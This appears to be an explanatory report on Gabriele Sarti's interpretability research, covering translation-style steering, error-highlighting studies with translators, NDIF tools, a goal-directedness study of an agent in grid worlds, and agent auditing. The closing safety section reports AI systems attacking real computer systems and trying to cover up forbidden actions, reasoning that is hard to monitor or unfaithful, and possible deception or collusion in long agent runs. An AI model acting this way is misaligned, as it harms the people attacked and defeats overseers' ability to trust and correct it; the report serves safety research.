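Suppose, for simplicity, that a feature is either on or off. If it is on in all 20 target prompts and off in all 20 others, it identifies the label completely and scores 1 bit. If it is on in 16 target prompts and 4 others, it scores 0.28, and if it is on in half of each, it scores 0. The researchers kept 40 of the highest-scoring features and recorded their average values. While the model translates, the program raises features of the target style to their average whenever they fall below it, and lowers features of the contrasting style to their average whenever they exceed it. A setting called α controls how strong the intervention is.

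The obvious alternative to steering is to put 20 of the translator's passages in the prompt. The table compares the two methods by the average probability the classifier gave to the target translator. The steering figures are for the version that uses the other human translator as the contrast.

| Model | No examples | 20 examples in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
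| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Steering did slightly better than examples, and their COMET scores were within 0.01 of each other. Sarti later described steering as "comparable" to prompting, which fits the figures better than the paper's conclusion that it outperforms the alternatives. On Llama, two simpler ways of altering activations scored higher on style (0.36 and 0.38) but slightly lower on COMET. An autoencoder was available for only one layer of that model, and that layer may not have been the best one to steer. Steering has the practical advantage that the model doesn't have to process 20 extra passages for each translation.

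Even the best of these scores is only about a third, and no readers or translators judged the results. A high score can also be meaningless. When the team raised α from the usual 5 to as much as 150, the classifiers rated nearly all the output as human-like for some languages, but much of it was incoherent.

Scalena and Sarti also asked whether steering and prompting change the model in the same way. They applied a probe trained only on activations from prompts with examples to steered activations. It detected the human style in about 94% of cases where steering had worked and in about 10% where it had failed. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign of similar mechanisms. The result shows that both methods have a similar effect on activations at the layer probed, but the model could still produce that effect in different ways.

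### QE4PE: do error highlights help?

Sarti's second study with translators tested a tool based on what happens inside the model. Word-level quality estimation predicts which words of a machine translation are wrong without using a reference translation. An editing program can highlight those words, and developers had generally assumed that more accurate highlights would be more useful. Sarti, Vilém Zouhar of ETH Zurich and colleagues tested this assumption in *QE4PE* (2025) with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch.

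Only 24 of the 42 did the main editing task. Another six had corrected the texts beforehand, and twelve assessed the results. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts, translated by Meta's open model NLLB. Three editors per language worked in each of four conditions:

- no highlights;
- "oracle" highlights on the words that at least two of three earlier professionals had changed;
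- highlights from XCOMET, a large model trained on errors that people had marked;
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty.

The last of these needs no labeled training data. The program scores the same translation ten times, randomly switching off a different part of the network each time (Monte Carlo dropout), and measures how much each token's log-probability varies. The probability of a well-supported word should barely change, so a large variance suggests a possible error.

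The table shows how much of the text the editors changed, and what share of those changes fell inside highlights.

| Highlights | Italian: text changed | Italian: changes inside highlights | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: changes inside highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 14% | – |
| Oracle | 12% | 45% | 10% | 53% |
| XCOMET | 16% | 22% | 9% | 33% |
| Model's uncertainty | 13% | 21% | 11% | 36% |

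The model's own uncertainty predicted edits about as well as XCOMET, but both did much worse than the oracle. Highlights seem to have made the Italian editors change more and the Dutch editors less, and the authors suggest cultural differences as one explanation. But each figure in the "None" row comes from three people, whose personal habits could explain some of the difference.

No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Two-thirds of the editors were slower on biomedical texts with highlights than without them, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Editors may need to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while an awkward phrase in a post takes seconds to fix. Overall quality ratings differed little between conditions.

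The clearest benefit involved serious errors. Before the experiment, the researchers had planted 13, for example by deleting a negation or replacing one enzyme's name with another. Editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these than editors without. The thesis summary describes this as a 15 to 20% reduction in critical errors, which is a different quantity. The sample of 13 errors is also small. The uncertainty method was the only one to highlight all 13 in both languages, but the test may have been easy for it because the model had not chosen the planted words itself. Mistakes that the model makes confidently would be harder to catch with this method.

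Most editors didn't think the highlights had improved their work or their speed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the six people given oracle highlights, which were made by professionals, said that they made editing easier. Sarti and colleagues believe that highlights add mental effort, and in their statistical model editing times rose with the share of text highlighted. If professionals' highlights are barely more welcome than automatic ones, better error detection alone is unlikely to make highlighting popular. The researchers suggest testing highlights that come with a proposed correction.

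### When annotators disagree about errors

Later in 2025, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues reused the edits from both studies in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, which compared 14 ways of detecting errors across 12 translation directions. Ten were unsupervised, meaning they needed no labelled errors. The simplest is surprisal, −log p(token), which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word it wrote. Others measure how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer, or how widely the model spreads its attention over the text.

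The table gives average precision, which measures how well a method ranks wrong words above correct ones. Random guessing scores roughly the share of words marked as errors, so figures are comparable only within a column. The third dataset, WMT24, comes from an annual translation competition.

| Method | DivEMT | QE4PE | WMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
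| Dropout variance | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| XCOMET, default | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET with confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| One editor's changes compared with the others' | – | 0.28 | – |

Dropout variance matched or beat XCOMET in its default form, which labels words as errors or not. On Italian translations from DivEMT, that form found only about 30% of the words that translators had changed. When Sarti and his coauthors used XCOMET's underlying probabilities instead, it became the best method on every dataset. The editors in QE4PE had seen the default version. Dropout variance also takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't work on models without dropout layers, such as the one used for WMT24.

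The last row of the table shows how little professionals agree on what needs correcting. Most evaluations treat one person's corrections as the truth. To check how much that matters, the researchers used the six sets of edits per language from QE4PE. They scored each word by the number of editors who changed it and repeated the comparison with every combination of editors. With a single editor, the confidence intervals of the leading methods largely overlapped, so a different editor could have produced a different winner. Adding editors made the comparison much more stable. Dropout variance improved especially fast and overtook default XCOMET, which suggests that the model's uncertainty tends to be high for the same words that editors disagree about. Sarti and colleagues recommend collecting several people's annotations before ranking such methods.

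### The thesis and its award

The University of Groningen awarded Sarti his doctorate on 11 December 2025 for *From Insights to Impact: Actionable Interpretability for Neural Machine Translation*. The thesis brings together the attribution tools (Inseq, PECoRe and MIRAGE), the work on controlling style, and the studies with translators. As in his 2022 plan, Sarti starts from the complaint that findings about how language models work internally "rarely translate into practical benefits for end users". He calls interpretability "actionable" when researchers put it to practical use and judge it by its effect on people's productivity, decisions and satisfaction.

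Orgad, Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if its insights guide anyone's actions toward a goal outside interpretability. They ask how concrete the proposed action is and how well the researchers have tested it, including against simple alternatives such as prompting, which often steers models better than interpretability methods do. By that standard, the style-steering method's result is respectable, since it matched prompting with 20 examples.

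Sarti describes the thesis as demonstrating "concrete improvements in professional translation workflows", but working translators tried only one of the methods it develops or adapts, the error highlights. With the highlights, they corrected more of the planted errors but mostly disliked the tool. The other user study, DivEMT, tested existing translation systems, and neither study tested the attribution tools or the style steering.

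In April 2026 the European Association for Machine Translation gave the thesis its best thesis award for 2025, the Anthony C. Clarke Award. EAMT (2026) reports four candidates, with "very little between the submissions". Reviewers scored each thesis on the difficulty of its topic, its relevance to machine translation and the strength of the resulting publications. The prize was €500 and an invitation to present the work at the association's 2026 conference in Tilburg.

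## Northeastern University: shared infrastructure, AI agents and safety (2026)

In 2026 Sarti joined the lab of David Bau, an assistant professor of computer science at Northeastern. Since 2024 Bau has been principal investigator of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs large open models on its servers so that researchers elsewhere can read and change the models' activations. The largest open models need more hardware than most university groups own. According to Northeastern's staff page, Sarti particularly wants cutting-edge interpretability research to be open to people who lack such resources.

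In March 2026 Sarti gave a talk to Bau's lab about what he was working on and why. At the time, NDIF planned to retire Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model and was trying to host newer reasoning models and Kimi, a Chinese model that also handles images.

### NNsight, nnterp and Workbench

Researchers access NDIF's models through three tools, which are easiest to compare on a common experiment called activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies some activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the copied activations carried information about the city.

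With NNsight, a Python library suited to inventing new methods, the researcher specifies every detail of this experiment, including which layer and position to copy. Developers name the parts of their models differently, so the same experiment may need new code for each model. The library nnterp, which Clément Dumas wrote and NDIF later adopted, uses the same names across models, so a single script works on several of them.

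Workbench is a website that requires no coding. It entered public beta in October 2025, according to a post on Sarti's Bluesky feed. It first offered only the logit lens, which shows the next token a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. By March 2026, users could also do patching by dragging arrows on the screen.

Sarti works mainly on nnterp and Workbench. In March he was adding a simpler layer to nnterp that lets users run a whole patching experiment with one command and returns the result in a standard form that is easy to save and reuse. He and his colleagues had also run a small study of the two tools in Bau's class, where students generally found it intuitive to get the same charts from both.

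### Evaluations, attribution and the coding-agent objection

Sarti argues for these tools by pointing to a split between behavioural evaluation and interpretability in language model research. Behavioural evaluations score what a model does on many tasks. They are easy to run on huge datasets, but a bad score doesn't show whether the model fails on one odd example or a whole class of them, or which of its components are responsible. Interpretability can address those questions, but patching every example in a large evaluation would take far too much computation. Sarti thinks the two are hard to combine mainly because no software connects them.

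He proposes running the evaluation on a fast commercial service and converting the records into a format that NDIF's tools can read. Researchers would then mark the few places worth examining closely, such as the last tokens before an agent starts reasoning, and run probes or patching only there.

In the same talk Sarti defended attribution, which many interpretability researchers now regard as outdated. They prefer to look for circuits, the groups of internal components that together produce a behaviour. Sarti pointed out that popular methods for finding circuits still use a form of attribution to decide which connections matter. This is mathematically true, but it does little to defend the heat maps of input tokens that critics have in mind. Circuit researchers apply gradients to internal components and can then check the result by intervening on them.

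Someone in the audience asked why anyone should build high-level tools if coding agents will soon write most research code. On request, an agent could set up a patching experiment in NNsight or build a custom interface for it. NDIF already publishes instructions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on how to use NNsight.

Sarti replied that standardisation would still make experiments easier to run, because one script could cover several models, and that classes at different universities would benefit from a common interface. He also found it quicker to try out an idea on a large model by dragging arrows than by writing code. He added that evaluation results can only feed into interpretability tools if both use the same format, and that there is no way to enforce one across custom programs. He accepted that people would still build their own programs for very specific, low-level experiments.

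The objection has become stronger since March. *SAEScientist-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that involve finding features in sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Sarti had used to imitate translators' styles. The best agents scored 92.9 for picking features that respond to the right concept, against 98.9 for the expert baseline. They were further behind at using the features to change a model's behaviour. Agents with higher general ability also tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.80), so this kind of research will probably get easier to automate.

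An agent still needs a machine that can hold the model, and a shared format helps agents as much as people. The objection therefore weakens the case for using Workbench in research much more than the case for NDIF's servers or nnterp.

### Does an agent pursue a goal?

Sarti's work applying both evaluations and interpretability to the same problem appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in Seoul in 2026. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because an agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well while that is useful to it.

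Mario Giulianelli of University College London conceived and led the project, with support from the AI safety research programme SPAR. Sarti advised on the interpretability experiments. He also built an online viewer for the results and the software that recorded the agent's runs, extracted activations and trained probes. Evgenii Kortukov designed the probes that reconstruct the agent's map, and Moksh Nirvaan designed the decoder for its plans.

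The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. It received a square grid as text, one token per cell, and had to reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right, one step per turn. The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (empty) to 1 (a maze). The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended early if the agent took 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. A move counted as correct if it was on a shortest route.

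On average, the agent made correct moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating, mirroring or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent does not seem to depend on quirks of the layout.

The researchers added a key in three further tests. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it was told to use as few steps as possible. Fewer than 3% of its moves were incorrect, but three-quarters of those went towards the key.

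The last test offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of them, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The authors suspect that the model learned from texts about games that keys are worth collecting. At the March talk, someone suggested replacing the key with an unrelated symbol to see whether the agent is drawn to keys or to any unusual object. Sarti thought that would be interesting to try. The three tests with keys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

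### A blurred map inside the model

To study how the agent represented its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. These tokens are only formatting markers, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens. Given these activations and a cell's coordinates, a probe predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produces a map of the grid.

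A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. It did best on 11×11 grids, with 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The maps are blurred because the probe tends to label several neighbouring cells as the goal. But its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

The authors also read the activations after the model had finished reasoning, just before it named its move. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. A separate decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning worked better, though the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The authors interpret these results as a sign that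 reasoning shifts the model's activations from the surroundings and a rough plan towards the next move.

The evidence for long plans is fairly weak. The paper compares the decoder with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. But routes through a grid often have straight stretches, so a decoder could beat random guessing just by repeating one direction.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own map. For each step, they worked out the best moves on the real grid and on the map they had decoded.

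| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. The authors conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of these matches could be coincidental. On open ground, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being correct on any map that slightly misplaces the goal. The share of mistakes that fit the decoded map is lowest in mazes, where usually only one direction is correct.

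The agent's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map at every density except 0.4, which is odd if the agent was acting on the decoded map. The authors think reducing each blurred area to a single position lost information. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make more moves count as correct.

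Probes can't show that the model uses the information they detect, so in March Sarti named causal experiments as the next step. The published paper includes some preliminary ones, in which the authors patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens, where the probes had detected the map, didn't change the agent's choices. The choices changed only when the authors patched all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence about an internal map. The map that the probes detected could be a by-product that has no effect on the agent's moves.

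When an audience member raised the idea of using more powerful probes, Sarti replied that it is always hard to know how much of the task the probe is doing instead of the model. Since the whole grid is in the prompt, a probe might recover parts of it even from an untrained network. A good check would be to compare the results with those from a randomised network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

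The setting was also very simple, because the agent could see the whole grid and each turn began with a fresh prompt. The authors had tried hiding unexplored cells, but GPT-OSS-20B kept running into walls and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but also returned to dead ends, so the authors left the version with hidden cells for later.

### Safety and long-running agents

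Sarti's safety concerns are about agents that work for long periods with little supervision. He explains them in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. Agents can now plan and carry out long tasks with tools that have real effects, which in his view makes safety work "an urgent necessity". A model's written reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer, so reading an agent's notes isn't enough. Collusion or deception might appear only over many steps, where current methods would struggle to detect it. Sarti adds that the most popular interpretability methods, including probes, were designed for single exchanges and toy tasks. He takes no position on AI regulation or timelines in the statement or the March talk.

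Sarti also co-wrote *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) with 37 others. In the two-week study, twenty researchers interacted with six AI agents that had email accounts and control of a computer. The researchers recorded both serious security failures and cases where the agents resisted manipulation. Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, interviewed him about the risks of autonomous AI in March 2026.

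In the statement, Sarti proposes to audit agents by combining attribution, which takes little compute, with counterfactual tests, which change one thing and check whether the agent still acts the same way. Suppose an agent reads 300 emails and documents and then deletes a customer's file. Removing each item in turn to find the cause would take 300 reruns. Attribution can rank all 300 with a single backward pass for each token of the decision, so the researcher only needs to rerun the agent with the top few removed. Sarti hopes to separate the influence of the model's own knowledge from that of retrieved documents and stored memory.

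The first step may be harder than it sounds. At the March talk, someone described a question-answering system covering thousands of documents, for which the team's machine could not compute the gradients. Sarti suggested methods that need only forward passes, but said they were less precise. Agents also tend to keep several copies of the same information in messages, notes and memory files, so removing only the top-ranked copy could make it wrongly appear to have had no effect. The same problem occurs with facts that a document mentions twice.

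In March, Sarti presented unfinished research that suggests one way to reduce the work involved. With collaborators in Italy, he scored each token of GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning by its influence on the final answer. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens and patched in the original activations, the model still reached its answer in most cases. Sarti acknowledged that this was less impressive than it looked, because the tokens they kept often included the answer itself.

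They then trained a probe to predict, while the model was still writing, which tokens would matter, and Sarti reported an accuracy of about 85 to 90%. A program can use this probe to choose between several continuations, and early results suggested that the model could reach mostly the same answers with much shorter reasoning. A similar probe might flag the important steps of an agent's work as they happen, without computing gradients each time. But the experiments so far involve questions with one final answer, while an agent makes many decisions of very different kinds.

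The largest AI companies have also turned towards practical uses of interpretability. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team used to aim at a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

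One of Lindsey's reasons is a concern Sarti shares, that a model's written reasoning can differ from its actual reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decisions.

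Sarti wants to use his auditing method to answer that second question. Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude's activations directly, but outsiders can't, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. Independent researchers therefore have to test such methods on open models, and many will need a service like NDIF for the largest ones.
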